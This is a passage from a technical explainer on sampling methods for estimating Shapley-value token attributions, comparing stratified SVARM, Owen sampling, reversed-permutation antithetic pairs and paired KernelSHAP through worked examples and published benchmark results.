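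Comparing methods at equal numbers of contributions also favors the new method unfairly, because a complementary contribution takes two calls, while a marginal contribution along a walk takes about one. The timings avoid that problem and still favor the new method. With 100 to 500 players, the basic and Neyman versions reached an average error of 10% in much less time than the older methods. The Bernstein version took so long to choose its samples that Zhang and colleagues left out some of its results for large games. That overhead matters much less if each call runs a large language model.

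### SVARM and Stratified SVARM

Kolpaczki and colleagues separately estimate the two weighted averages from the first section, one over the coalitions with a token and one over those without it, instead of working with differences. For token 1 in the running game, these averages are 6.5 and 0.5.

Their simpler algorithm, SVARM (Shapley Value Approximation without Requesting Marginals), alternates between two ways of drawing a coalition. One chooses size s with probability proportional to 1/s and updates the "present" average of every token in the coalition. The other chooses s with probability proportional to 1/(n − s) and updates the "absent" average of every token outside it. Only these distributions give the coalitions in each token's average the right Shapley weights, so a plain average is enough. Each draw updates n/Hₙ tokens on average, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 24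 tokens when n = 128.

Stratified SVARM splits both averages by coalition size. Suppose the sampler draws {1, 2}, which has value 7. It records the 7 under "present, size 2" for tokens 1 and 2, and under "absent, size 2" for token 3. Every coalition falls into exactly one stratum of every token, so every call updates all n estimates. Each token's estimate is the average of its "present" stratum means minus the average of its "absent" stratum means. For token 1, the true stratum means are 2, 4.5 and 13 with the token present, and 0, 0.5 and 1 with it absent.

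A constant added to v adds sampling error to the unstratified estimator in the first section but not to this one, because it raises every stratum mean by the same amount. Any part of v that depends only on the number of tokens present also adds no sampling error here. The subset sizes can be sampled in any proportion, because the strata keep the weighting correct.

Some strata are so small that Kolpaczki and colleagues evaluate them completely. They call the model on all coalitions of size 0, 1, n − 1 and n, which takes 2n + 2 calls. A warm-up then gives each remaining stratum one sample. It takes few calls because ⌈n/s⌉ coalitions of size s can cover all n tokens. For 128 tokens, the two steps together take about 1,530 calls. In the three-token game, the first step already evaluates every coalition, so the method only makes sense for four or more tokens. The algorithm stores 2n averages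 for each token, or 2n² in all. For 128 tokens, that means 32,768 averages and as many counters, which take up about half a megabyte. Quadratic memory is therefore manageable for a text of this length, but a quadratic number of model calls would be too many.

The variance of a SVARM estimate is at most

2Hₙ(σ₊² + σ₋²) / (B − 2n)

where σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the coalition values with and without the token, and B is the budget. For Stratified SVARM the bound is

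(2 log n / n) × Σ (σ²₊,ₛ + σ²₋,ₛ) / B′

where the sum runs over the sampled strata and B′ is the budget left after the warm-up. If the variances do not depend on n, both bounds grow with log n, while the variance of permutation sampling grows with n.

That comparison depends heavily on its assumption. If a value function lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when a token joins, the contributions along any order are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so their squares also add up to at most 1. The tokens' variances σ² therefore sum to at most 1, and the average MSE of permutation sampling with B calls is at most about 1/B, however long the text is. A text classifier's output can fall when a token joins, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to it. But it shows that the marginal contributions may become less variable as the text grows, and then the advantage in the formula can disappear.

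Kolpaczki and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of calls, averaging the MSE over 100 repetitions. They used three artificial games with 20, 50 and 100 players and three explanation tasks with 14 players each, one of which was a sentiment classifier on film reviews of at most 14 tokens. Fourteen players have 16,384 coalitions, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values. On the artificial games, Stratified SVARM had clearly lower error than permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. On the explanation tasks it had higher error than KernelSHAP, and only a variant that never evaluates the same coalition twice and omits the warm-up matched KernelSHAP. Kolpaczki and colleagues suspect that the small number of players is part of the reason, since one call updates more estimates in a larger game. The structure of the games may matter more. In the 100-player game, the value of a coalition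 is the largest weight among its members, so a coalition's size alone predicts much of its value.

### Strata of inclusion probability

Another way to avoid n² strata is to use a few levels of a probability q instead of every coalition size, and include each of the other tokens independently with probability q. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that the Shapley value is the average of the expected marginal contribution over all q from 0 to 1. The multilinear extension, the function behind this result, gives the expected value of v for any set of inclusion probabilities. For token 1 the expected contribution is 2 + 4q + 6q², and the area under this curve is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The same curve holds for a text of any length, so ten levels of q can replace 128 positions.

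*Approximating the Shapley Value and Shapley Interactions* (Kolpaczki, 2025) describes how Okhrati and Lipani (2020) turned this into Owen sampling. They fix equally spaced levels of q, estimate the expected contribution at each level by sampling, and integrate numerically over the levels. The fixed levels cause a bias. With q at 0, 1/2 and 1, the expected contributions of token 1 are 2, 5.5 and 12. Their plain average is 6.5, and the trapezoidal rule, which gives the end points half weight, yields 6.25. More samples at these levels reduce the variance but not the bias. With eleven levels, the plain average is 6.1 and the trapezoidal rule yields 6.01.

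The bias is worse for effects that need many tokens at once. If a token adds 1 only when 19 particular others are present, its expected contribution is q¹⁹, which stays near zero for most of the interval and rises steeply near q = 1. The token's Shapley value is 0.05, but with eleven levels a plain average gives 0.105 and the trapezoidal rule gives 0.065, which is still 30% too high.

Drawing a new q at random from the whole interval for every sample removes the bias, because each marginal contribution is then sampled with probability equal to its Shapley weight, as Kolpaczki notes, but it also removes the strata. Dividing the interval into ten equal parts and drawing one random q in each keeps some stratification. The estimate is still unbiased, because the ten draws together cover the interval evenly, and for token 1 this removes about 99% of the variance that comes from differences in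 q. In a long text, the total variance per contribution falls from 20 to about 11.6, the same as with 128 position strata. Each contribution still takes two calls, so for the same number of calls the variance is about 23, and permutation walks remain slightly better.

### How much a perfect allocation would help

Kolpaczki, Haselbeck and Hüllermeier (2024, reprinted in Kolpaczki's dissertation) examined how much accuracy stratified estimators lose because the variances are unknown beforehand. They derived the best allocation of samples for two kinds of estimator, one that samples marginal contributions by position and one that samples coalitions as Stratified SVARM does. They then compared versions given all the variances in advance with versions that estimated or ignored them.

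For Stratified SVARM, the best number of coalitions of size s is proportional to

√( Σᵢ [ σ²₊,ₛ / s + σ²₋,ₛ / (n − s) ] )

with the variances of token i's "present" and "absent" strata at that size. This has the same form as the rule of Zhang and colleagues, but with variances of coalition values instead of differences. The practical version, Adaptive SVARM, runs the warm-up twice so that every stratum has two samples. For 128 tokens this and the exact strata take about 2,800 calls, against the 64,500 of the pilot for position strata. It spends half of the remaining budget evenly over the sizes and estimates the variances from the results. In the second half it tops up each size until the totals match the best allocation for the whole budget. If a size already has too many samples, the algorithm leaves it out and recalculates the rest. A continuous version updates the target after every call.

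Kolpaczki and his co-authors also say that Castro's two-stage algorithm uses variances to allocate the second half of its samples, which they call an error because Neyman's rule requires standard deviations.

They tested all the methods with 50 repetitions on explanation tasks with 12 to 20 players and on artificial games. In some tasks the players were the features of a tabular dataset, and a coalition's value was the accuracy of a random forest trained on only its features. In others the value was a single prediction, such as an image classifier's confidence after each removed part of the picture was filled with its mean colour.

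For marginal contributions, knowing the variances would have helped considerably on all but one of the datasets. The two-stage method recovered a visible part of that gain on two tasks. On others it gained nothing or did worse than plain permutation sampling. On one dataset, permutation sampling also beat the version given the exact variances. This fits the calculation for long texts in the previous section, where perfect allocation only made up for the second call that each contribution needs.

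The gap between Stratified SVARM and the version given the variances was smaller, and on one dataset there was none. Adaptive SVARM closed the gap once the second phase had run long enough. By the end of the budget, its error was lower than Stratified SVARM's by 28% and 33% on two feature-importance tasks, 18% on the image classifier and 70% on an artificial game. Because Adaptive SVARM had by then matched the version given the variances, these figures are also a fair estimate of the gap. MSE is inversely proportional to the budget, so reducing it by 18% is equivalent to making 22% more calls, and reducing it by 33% is equivalent to making 49% more. Updating the target continuously made no noticeable difference.

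The adaptive method works better here than for position strata because the allocation for each size depends on a sum over all tokens, so a poor variance estimate in one stratum hardly changes it. The same sum also limits the benefit, since the allocation cannot direct calls to the tokens that need them most. In the running game with 125 irrelevant tokens added, a perfect allocation would lower the average MSE of Stratified SVARM by about 20%.

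### The cost of working with coalition values

That padded game also shows the main weakness of these methods. If Stratified SVARM draws all sizes equally often, the variance of a token's estimate is about 1/B times the average, over all q, of

σ₊²(q) / q + σ₋²(q) / (1 − q)

where q is the fraction of the text that is present and the two variances are those of the coalition values with and without the token. The corresponding calculation for the other methods gives these variances, each multiplied by the number of calls and ignoring the warm-up:

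| Token | Shapley value | Permutation walks | Complementary contributions | SVARM | Stratified SVARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 6 | 2,560 | 39 | 266 | 32 |
| Token 2 | 5 | 2,560 | 57 | 326 | 41 |
| Token 3 | 2 | 1,024 | 87 | 467 | 57 |
| Each irrelevant token | 0 | 0 | 135 | 617 | 99 |
| Average over 128 tokens | | 48 | 134 | 611 | 97 |

For token 1, Stratified SVARM has an eightieth of the variance of permutation walks. With 10,000 calls, its standard error is about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for walks. Yet its average MSE is twice as high, because walks make no error on irrelevant tokens, which add exactly 0 in every order. Stratified SVARM compares the average value of the sampled coalitions that contain a token with the average of those that don't, and these averages differ by chance because tokens 1, 2 and 3 are not equally frequent in both. With 10,000 calls, the standard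 error for each irrelevant token is about 0.1. This hardly matters for finding the three relevant tokens, but it adds up over 125 tokens. This error would not have shown up in the artificial games of Zhang and colleagues, since every player in them has a positive Shapley value.

The table also favors the reuse methods because only three tokens have any effect. Suppose each of the other 125 tokens adds or subtracts 1, about half each way, regardless of which other tokens are present. The figures for permutation walks don't change, because a constant contribution has no variance. Every token's figure rises by about 125 for Stratified SVARM, which brings the average to 222, and by about 250 for complementary contributions. Both methods now pick up noise from every token, because their variance depends on how much the values of same-sized coalitions differ rather than on how much a token's contribution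 changes from one coalition to another.

In a text without interactions, token j always adds the same amount aⱼ, so one walk of 128 tokens gives all the Shapley values exactly. Stratified SVARM's estimates still have a variance of about Σ(aⱼ − ā)²/B, where ā is the mean of the aⱼ, and this is zero only if all the aⱼ are equal. KernelSHAP would also be exact here, given enough samples to fit its regression.

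## Reversed permutations as antithetic pairs

The error of permutation walks comes entirely from interactions. Following each random order with a walk through the same order backwards cancels much of this error without extra model calls. An order and its reverse form an antithetic pair. In the running game, token 1 adds 2 in the order 1, 2, 3 and 12 in the order 3, 2, 1. The first number is below its Shapley value of 6 and the second is above it, and their average of 7 is closer than either.

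### The variance of a pair

Let X be a token's contribution in a random order and Y its contribution in the reverse. Reversing a uniformly random order gives another uniformly random order, so X and Y have the same mean and the same variance σ². Their average is therefore unbiased, and its variance is

Var((X + Y)/2) = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = (σ²/2)(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. Two independent orders take the same number of calls and have a variance of σ²/2. Pairing thus multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ, which is 0 at best and 2 at worst.

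The six orders of the running game form three equally likely pairs:

| Order and reverse | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 12, average 7 | 5 and 1, average 3 | 6 and 0, average 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 2 and 12, average 7 | 11 and 1, average 6 | 0 and 0, average 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 6 and 2, average 4 | 1 and 11, average 6 | 6 and 0, average 3 |

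The pair averages of token 1 are 7, 7 and 4. Their variance is 2, compared with 10 for the average of two independent orders, so ρ is −0.8. Token 2 has the same variance and correlation. For token 3, the variance falls from 4 to 2, so ρ is −0.5. Ten pairs take sixty calls and give token 1's estimate a variance of 0.2, compared with 1 for independent orders using the same number of calls.

### Why two-way interactions cancel

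In the reverse order, the tokens that came after token i come before it. Every other token therefore precedes i in exactly one of the two orders. Suppose v contains no interaction of more than two tokens:

v = a₀ + Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ aⱼₖxⱼxₖ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of tokens. When token i arrives, it adds aᵢ, plus aᵢⱼ for every token j that is already there. Its two contributions are

- in the original order, aᵢ + the sum of aᵢⱼ over all j before i
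- in the reverse order, aᵢ + the sum of aᵢⱼ over all j after i

Token i's contributions in an order and its reverse together contain every aᵢⱼ exactly once, so their average is aᵢ + ½ Σ aᵢⱼ, with the sum over all the other tokens. This is the Shapley value, which splits each product equally between its two tokens. The average doesn't depend on the order, so any single pair gives the exact value, even reading the text from left to right and then from right to left. For 128 tokens, one pair takes 256 calls.

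Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) published this proof in *Shapley Values* because they could find none in the literature. The result was already in the SHAP library's manual, stated for the library's permutation explainer, which samples each order together with its reverse. Witter and colleagues' measurements of the library's permutation results therefore presumably already include the benefit of pairing.

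The proof uses only the terms of v that contain token i, so one pair gives the exact value of any token with no interactions above order two, even if the other tokens have higher-order interactions with each other. Mayer and Wüthrich checked a version of this on a game with five players, in which two players interacted only with each other and the other three were combined in an exponential. One pair gave the exact values of the first two players, −0.8153 and −0.1830. For the other three it gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, when the true values were −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78.

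Those three estimates are far off, but their sum is correct, as it would be even without reversal. If v is a sum of functions that each depend on a separate group of players, the contributions within each group add up to that group's total on every walk. In a text whose sentences did not interact, a single walk would give the exact total for each sentence, and more walks would be needed only to divide that total among the words.

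### Interactions of three or more tokens

Suppose that k tokens release an amount c when all of them are present, and that nothing else in the text matters. A token contributes c if it arrives last of the k, which has probability 1/k, and 0 otherwise. The pair average is c/2 if the token comes either first or last among them, and 0 if it comes anywhere in between. Working out both variances gives

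ρ = −1/(k − 1)

so pairing leaves a fraction (k − 2)/(k − 1) of the variance. Nothing remains for two tokens, half remains for three, three quarters for five and 89% for ten. Pairing never hurts with a single interaction of this kind, but it helps less and less as more tokens have to be present together.

In the running game, reversal removes all the variance from 2x₁, x₂ and 4x₁x₂. Only the variance from 6x₁x₂x₃ remains, so all three tokens have the same variance of 2. The three-factor example in Jansma (2026), *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, has a much weaker three-way term, equal in size to each two-way term. There, pairing reduces the variance for the first factor from 7/9 to 1/18, a factor of 14.

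None of these figures depends on the length of the text, because only the relative order of the interacting tokens matters. Position strata, by contrast, lose most of their benefit once irrelevant tokens surround the important ones. In the running game padded to 128 tokens, reversed pairs reduce the variance for token 1 multiplied by the number of calls from 2,560 to 512. Stratified SVARM still does far better for that token, at 32, but averaged over all 128 tokens, the figure is 12 for reversed pairs, 48 for independent walks and 97 for Stratified SVARM. Reversed pairs do well on this average because, like independent walks, they have zero error on tokens that don't interact.

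### Three-token parity

Now let v be 1 if an odd number of three tokens is present and 0 otherwise. A token adds 1 if it arrives first, −1 if it arrives second and 1 if it arrives third. Reversal swaps first and third place and keeps second place, so both orders in a pair always give the same number and their correlation is +1. The variance is 8/9 for a single order, 4/9 for the average of two independent orders and 8/9 for the average of a pair. The reverse walk uses three calls and adds no information, so for the same number of calls, pairing has twice the variance of independent sampling.

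Position strata remove all the variance in this game, since the position alone determines the contribution. But with 125 irrelevant tokens added, they remove only 10% of it. Because they need two calls per contribution, they then have 1.8 times the variance of independent walks for the same number of calls. Reversed pairs still have twice the variance of independent walks, so independent walks would be the best of the three in a long text.

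With four tokens instead of three, the same rule makes every pair exact. The other three tokens are split between those before and those after a given token, so one group has an even number of tokens and the other an odd number. The token adds 1 in one order and −1 in the other, which average to 0, its Shapley value. So interaction order alone doesn't determine whether reversal works. Reversal cancels the odd part of a token's contribution, which is the part that changes sign when its predecessors and successors trade places. This division into odd and even parts also governs paired sampling in KernelSHAP. Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using the exactness result to identify games with no interaction above order two. The four-token game shows that this test can mislead, because every pair agrees even though the game contains a four-way interaction.

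### Learning which orders to pair

Reversal is only one way to match orders. Any fixed rearrangement of the positions keeps the estimate unbiased, because it also turns a uniformly random order into a uniformly random order. Illés and Kerényi use this freedom in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*. Their algorithm looks for a good matching for one player at a time:

1. Draw a number of random orders and record what the player adds in each.
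2. For every two positions, swap their occupants in all these orders and measure the covariance between the player's contributions before and after.
3. Match positions greedily, starting with the most negative covariance.
4. Draw new orders, and pair each one with the order that results from making all the matched swaps at once.

Plain reversal matches the first position with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. In three-token parity, the algorithm could instead swap the first two positions and leave the third in place. This gives a correlation of −0.5 and halves the variance, whereas reversal doubles it.

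Illés and Kerényi tested the method on eight games, one with 51 players and seven with 100. They report a variance at least as low as that of independent sampling in seven of the eight games, and an improvement of almost 60% on average in five. The 60% matches the reduction in standard deviation at the best setting they tried for each of the five games, which corresponds to about 75% less variance.

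For most of these games, one can work out what plain reversal would have achieved:

| Game with 100 players | Correlation, learned pairing | Correlation, plain reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of complete pairs of shoes, where each player owns a left or a right shoe | −0.83 | −1 |
| Cheapest network connecting players on a ring to a source | −0.93 | −0.985 |
| Square of the coalition's size | −0.99 | −1 |
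| Half the coalition's size, rounded down | −1.00 | −1 |
| Majority vote | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The learned correlations come from 9,500 learning orders. In the first four games, reversal does at least as well as the learned correlations and needs no learning. Those games are four of the five successes. The fifth is a bankruptcy game, in which the learned correlation levelled off at −0.56.

The network game illustrates the proof. Connecting a player directly to the source costs 101, and linking two neighbours costs 1. Each player therefore adds 101 to the total cost, minus 100 for each neighbour already present, and these reductions are two-way interactions. The only exception occurs when the last player closes the ring, which makes one link unnecessary. That interaction involves all 100 players and accounts for the 1.5% of the variance that remains after reversal.

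Removing one player from a game can turn pairing from exact to harmful. Suppose a coalition's value is half its size, rounded down, so a player adds 1 in even positions and 0 in odd ones. With 100 players, reversal moves every player from an even position to an odd one or back, so each pair averages to the exact Shapley value. With 99 players, reversal keeps even positions even and odd positions odd. Both permutations in a pair then give a player the same contribution, which doubles the variance compared with the same number of independent permutations.

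In the majority vote, a player adds 1 only when it arrives in position 51, which happens in 1% of orders. Illés and Kerényi show that when contributions are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, no pairing can push their correlation below −p/(1 − p), for p up to one half. Here that limit is about −0.01, so even the ideal pairing would reduce the variance by only about 1%. Reversal does so little for large interactions for the same reason, since with p = 1/k the limit is −1/(k − 1), exactly the correlation that reversal achieves. If the value function for a text classifier records only the predicted label, the classifier behaves much like a voting game, because few tokens change the label when they arrive. The classifier's probability or log-odds output is then a better choice, if the task allows it.

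Learning also takes very many samples. There are about n²/2 pairs of positions, and a third of the swaps change which players precede the chosen one, so each learning order requires about n²/6 further contributions. In the network game, 1,000 learning orders used nearly all of the 1.7 million samples available, and the standard deviation was 3.2 times that of independent sampling. With only two learning orders, the correlations in the eight games were between +0.76 and +1, because the algorithm had mostly learned to duplicate its own orders. For 128 tokens, 100 learning orders would take about 273,000 contributions per token, or 35 million for the whole text. Learned pairing is impractical for prompts, though the analysis behind it is useful for judging plain reversal.

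### Tests on trees, networks and images

Mitchell and colleagues made the first broad comparison on machine learning models. They took plain reversal from work by Lomeli and colleagues (2019) on functions of permutations. Reversed pairs beat stratified sampling in their test on gradient-boosted trees. The test used six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features, covering house prices, bank marketing, breast cancer, census incomes, the release years of songs and an artificial regression problem. For each dataset, they explained ten predictions, repeated every estimate 25 times and measured the MSE against the exact values.

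Reversed pairs also had lower errors than plain permutation sampling and two forms of Owen sampling on all six datasets. Mitchell and colleagues name only the best-performing method, so readers have to get the ranking of plain and stratified sampling from the plots.

They then used reversed pairs as the baseline for new methods, testing on the same trees, small neural networks and an image classifier, ResNet50. For the images, they cut each picture into 256 tiles and blacked out the absent ones. With 100 orders, one explanation took 25,700 model evaluations, or about 40 seconds on a graphics card of the time. They avoided language tasks because Shapley values are hard to compute and interpret with so many inputs, so the image test is the closest in size to a long text.

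### From pairs to larger sets of orders

The new methods treat an order as a point in space. The order 2, 3, 1 puts token 1 in position 3, token 2 in position 1 and token 3 in position 2, which gives the point (3, 1, 2). Subtracting the average position, 2, from each coordinate leaves (1, −1, 0). For the reverse order, 1, 3, 2, the same steps give the opposite point, (−1, 1, 0). All orders of n tokens lie on a sphere, and an antithetic pair is two opposite points on it. No two points on the sphere can be further apart, but a sampler that draws many pairs can also spread the pairs evenly.

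Orthogonal spherical codes do this with perpendicular directions. The algorithm draws n − 1 random directions at right angles to one another, adds their opposites, and turns each direction into an order by sorting its coordinates. Each of the 2(n − 1) orders is uniformly random on its own, so the estimate remains unbiased. In the running game, two perpendicular directions and their opposites give a set of four orders. The six possible orders form a hexagon, so two perpendicular directions never produce the same pair. The estimate for token 1 therefore averages two different entries from the list 7, 7, 4, which gives 7 or 5.5. Its variance is 0.5, half that of two independently drawn pairs.

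Sobol permutations start from a Sobol sequence, a standard list of points that fills a cube more evenly than random points do. The algorithm maps these points to the sphere and again sorts their coordinates to obtain orders. Kernel herding adds one order at a time, picking from 25 random candidates the one least similar to those already chosen. The similarity of two orders is the share of token pairs that they arrange the same way. Sequential Bayesian quadrature works similarly but also gives the orders different weights.

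For trees and small neural networks, orthogonal codes were the most reliable of these. On the trees, they matched reversed pairs with few samples and did better on all six datasets as the number of samples grew. Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well with 8 or 10 features but did worse than reversed pairs on the trees with 90 and 107 features. Sobol permutations did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six tree datasets but had the lowest estimated error in all eight image cases. The other new methods were not significantly better than reversed pairs on the images. The tree results deserve more trust because no exact values exist for the images. The error there is estimated from the spread of 25 runs around their own average, which misses any error common to all the runs.

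Mitchell and colleagues also measured how evenly each method spreads its orders, without using any model. Their discrepancy score multiplies the worst-case error, so lower is better:

| Players | Orders | Reversed pairs | Orthogonal codes | Sobol | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
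| 200 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.026 |

For 10 players and 1,000 orders, herding's score is half that of reversed pairs. For 200 players and 100 orders, no method improves on reversed pairs by more than about 3%. In theory, herding's error can be inversely proportional to the number of orders instead of to its square root. But for 200 players, using ten times as many orders divides herding's score by only about 3.2, which is the square-root rate.

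The likely reason is that, on a long text, a sampler draws too few orders for orthogonality to constrain them much. A complete orthogonal set for 128 tokens has 254 orders and takes about 32,500 calls. With 2,000 calls, a sampler has only about 16 orders, or eight perpendicular directions out of 127, and these hardly restrict how any three particular tokens are arranged. The 100 orders in the image test were likewise only a fifth of a complete set for 256 tiles.

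Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Selecting 1,000 orders of 200 players took 242 seconds with herding, 2 with Sobol permutations and 0.6 with orthogonal codes. The time grows with the square of the number of orders for herding, with the cube for Bayesian quadrature, and linearly for Sobol permutations and orthogonal codes. In the image test, herding added 3 seconds and Bayesian quadrature 6 to the 41 seconds of other computation. Calls to a large language model are much slower, so even those times would hardly matter. Orthogonal codes are easy to add and seem unlikely to do harm, but for a prompt with a small budget, the reversed pairs should already provide most of the gain.

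### A climate model with exact values

Jansma tested reversal outside machine learning in September 2026, on how much each of 14 factors, such as carbon dioxide, methane or volcanic eruptions, contributes to warming in a simplified climate model called FaIR. The value of a coalition is the number of degree-years above 2 °C accumulated by 2100 when only its members change. He ran the model on all 16,384 coalitions to obtain exact Shapley values. They sum to 141.3 degree-years, with 126.8 for carbon dioxide, 17.4 for methane and negative values for some other factors.

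Each error below is the median, over 200 repetitions, of the largest error among the 14 factors. With 10,000 orders, the error was 0.253 degree-years for independent orders and 0.0388 for reversed pairs, which is 6.5 times lower. Independent sampling would need about 42 times as many orders to match the pairs. Nobody would use 10,000 orders in practice, since they cover about 97% of all coalitions. A more realistic run with 25 reversed pairs needed 546 model evaluations and had an error of 0.52. Jansma compares this with an error of 4.76 for 25 independent orders, but those needed only 292 evaluations. By the square-root rule, 50 independent orders would have an error of about 3.4, again 6.5 times higher than with pairs.

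He explains the gain by the covariance between a factor's contributions in the two orders. Pairing reduces the variance only when this covariance is negative, and a positive covariance can increase it. A correlation of about −0.98 would account for the measured ratio. This is plausible here because carbon dioxide dominates the result. The other factors add or remove degree-years directly when carbon dioxide is included, but change little without it because the temperature probably stays near or below the threshold. Most of the variance would then come from two-way interactions with carbon dioxide, which reversal cancels. A text classifier that reacts to one decisive word could behave similarly, but pairing might help much less for a long prompt whose effect depends on many tokens in combination.

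The samples can show which case applies. For each token, the variance of the pair averages divided by half the variance of the single contributions estimates 1 + ρ, and computing it requires no extra model calls. With ten pairs, the estimate for a single token is rough, but summing each variance over all tokens before dividing gives a steadier ratio. If the ratio is above 1, independent orders are the better choice.

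*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends reversal as a simple way to reduce variance and also suggests sampling until the standard errors fall below a preset limit. With reversed pairs, those standard errors have to be calculated from the pair averages. Treating the 20 contributions from ten pairs as independent would give token 1 in the running game a standard error of 1 instead of the correct 0.45, and the sampler would continue long after it could have stopped. In three-token parity, the same mistake would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4, and the sampler would stop too early.

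## Complementary coalitions in KernelSHAP

An order and its reverse pass through complementary coalitions. In the running game, the order 1, 2, 3 passes through {1} and {1, 2}, and its reverse passes through {3} and {2, 3}. KernelSHAP draws coalitions instead of orders, so pairing is simpler, and the program just evaluates the complement of each coalition it draws as well. Covert and Lee proposed this paired sampling in the same paper as their unbiased variant of KernelSHAP, and found that pairing sped up convergence.

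The solution of KernelSHAP's regression has the form A⁻¹b. The matrix A depends only on how often tokens occur together in the coalitions, while the vector b also depends on the coalitions' values. Since the exact form of A is known, the unbiased variant estimates only b. The original estimates both from the same sample, so the errors in A and b partly cancel, and in a text without interactions they cancel completely. This helps to explain why the original had the lower variance on the census data. Mayer and Wüthrich have since shown that the original is not strictly unbiased, because a random sample may contain too few different coalitions to determine the coefficients, and then there is no single estimate. In their example with four players, the bias was negligible.

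Suppose four calls evaluate {1}, {2} and their complements, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. As in the first section, {1} and {2, 3} give token 1 a value of 7, and {2} and {1, 3} give token 2 a value of 6. This leaves 0 for token 3, because the three values must add up to 13. The other two choices of two pairs give 7, 3, 3 and 4, 6, 3. An order and its reverse gave the same results in the previous section, because with three tokens they pass through exactly two complementary pairs. The MSE, averaged over the tokens, is 2 with pairing and 6.3 for four different coalitions chosen at random.

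### The odd and even parts of a value function

Any value function v splits into two parts:

odd part: (v(S) − v(N \ S)) / 2

even part: (v(S) + v(N \ S)) / 2

The value v(S) is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped with its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. The odd part is half the complementary contribution that Zhang and colleagues sample.

| Coalition and complement | Values | Odd part | Even part |
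|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and the empty coalition | 13 and 0 | 6.5 and −6.5 | 6.5 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 7 and 0 | 3.5 and −3.5 | 3.5 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. The Shapley formula gives a coalition and its complement the same weight and opposite signs, so the even part, which is equal on both, cancels. For token 1 in the running game, the even part gives marginal contributions of −5, 2, −2 and 5 when the token joins the empty coalition, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}, respectively. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these average to 0. The odd part gives 7, 4, 4 and 7, which average to 6, the correct Shapley value, under the same weights.

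An estimator can therefore ignore the even part. A regression on single coalitions instead fits all of v, so any even part that the fit cannot reproduce acts like noise in the coefficients.

### Why pairing separates the two parts

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved that paired sampling removes this interference. Let g be the function that the regression fits to v. At a coalition S, write O for the error in the odd part, which is the odd part of v minus the odd part of g, and E for the error in the even part. The total error at S is E + O. At the complement, the odd parts change sign and the even parts don't, so the error is E − O. A paired sample always contains both, with the same weight, and together they contribute

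(E + O)² + (E − O)² = 2E² + 2O²

With complementary pairs, the cross terms cancel, so the total squared error is the sum of one term that depends only on the odd part of g and one that depends only on the even part. The regression therefore minimises each separately. With single coalitions, each coalition leaves a cross term 2EO, and the fit can distort the odd part to compensate for an error in the even part.

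The proof needs three conditions. First, a coalition and its complement must have equal weights, which holds for KernelSHAP because its weights are symmetric in s and n − s. Second, if the regression can fit a function, it must also be able to fit that function's even and odd parts. Third, the requirement that the fit match v exactly at the empty and full coalitions must split into separate constraints on the even and odd parts. It does, because fixing both values fixes half their sum and half their difference, which determine the even and odd parts at those coalitions.

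The even part of KernelSHAP's additive fit is a constant, and the values at the empty and full coalitions determine it. With paired sampling, the coefficients therefore depend only on the odd part of v.

Adding all two-way interactions to paired KernelSHAP's regression would not change its Shapley values, though for 128 tokens it would add 8,128 coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, under pairing, a regression with interactions up to an odd order k gives the same Shapley values as one with interactions up to order k + 1, because the additional terms enlarge only the even part.

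This also explains a result that Mayer and Wüthrich had proved directly. If v has no interactions above order two, paired KernelSHAP is exact as soon as the sample determines the coefficients. This requires n − 1 suitable coalitions and their complements, for example the single-token coalitions for all tokens but one. For 128 tokens, that makes 256 calls including the empty and full texts, the same number needed to evaluate one order and its reverse. Each token's estimate is then the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last.

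Reversed orders still have one advantage over paired KernelSHAP. Higher-order interactions among other tokens can distort paired KernelSHAP's estimate for a token that has no such interactions itself. In Mayer and Wüthrich's five-player game, one order and its reverse gave the first player's exact value of −0.815, while paired KernelSHAP estimated −0.859 after 100 random samples.

### The variance at equal numbers of calls

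Mayer and Wüthrich also derived the variance of KernelSHAP for large samples, with and without pairing. To check the formulas, they ran 1,000 simulations of a four-player game at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536. The formulas were already accurate at 256. The quantities in them can be estimated from the sample itself, so a single run of KernelSHAP can also provide standard errors.

They prove that pairing never increases this variance. However, their theorem compares m pairs with m single coalitions, and the pairs take twice as many calls. For the same number of calls, pairing is worthwhile only if it at least halves the variance per sample.

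The same formulas show when it does. Let r(S) be the residual, which is what remains of v(S) after subtracting v(∅) and the Shapley values of the tokens in S. Like any function of coalitions, it has an odd and an even part. With B calls, the variance summed over all tokens is

single coalitions: c × (mean of r_odd² + mean of r_even²) / B

complementary pairs: c × 2 × mean of r_odd² / B

where c is the same constant in both lines and the means give every coalition size equal weight. Pairing removes the even residual and doubles the contribution of the odd one, because a sample of B calls has only B/2 independent pairs. It lowers the total variance if the even residual is larger than the odd one in mean square.

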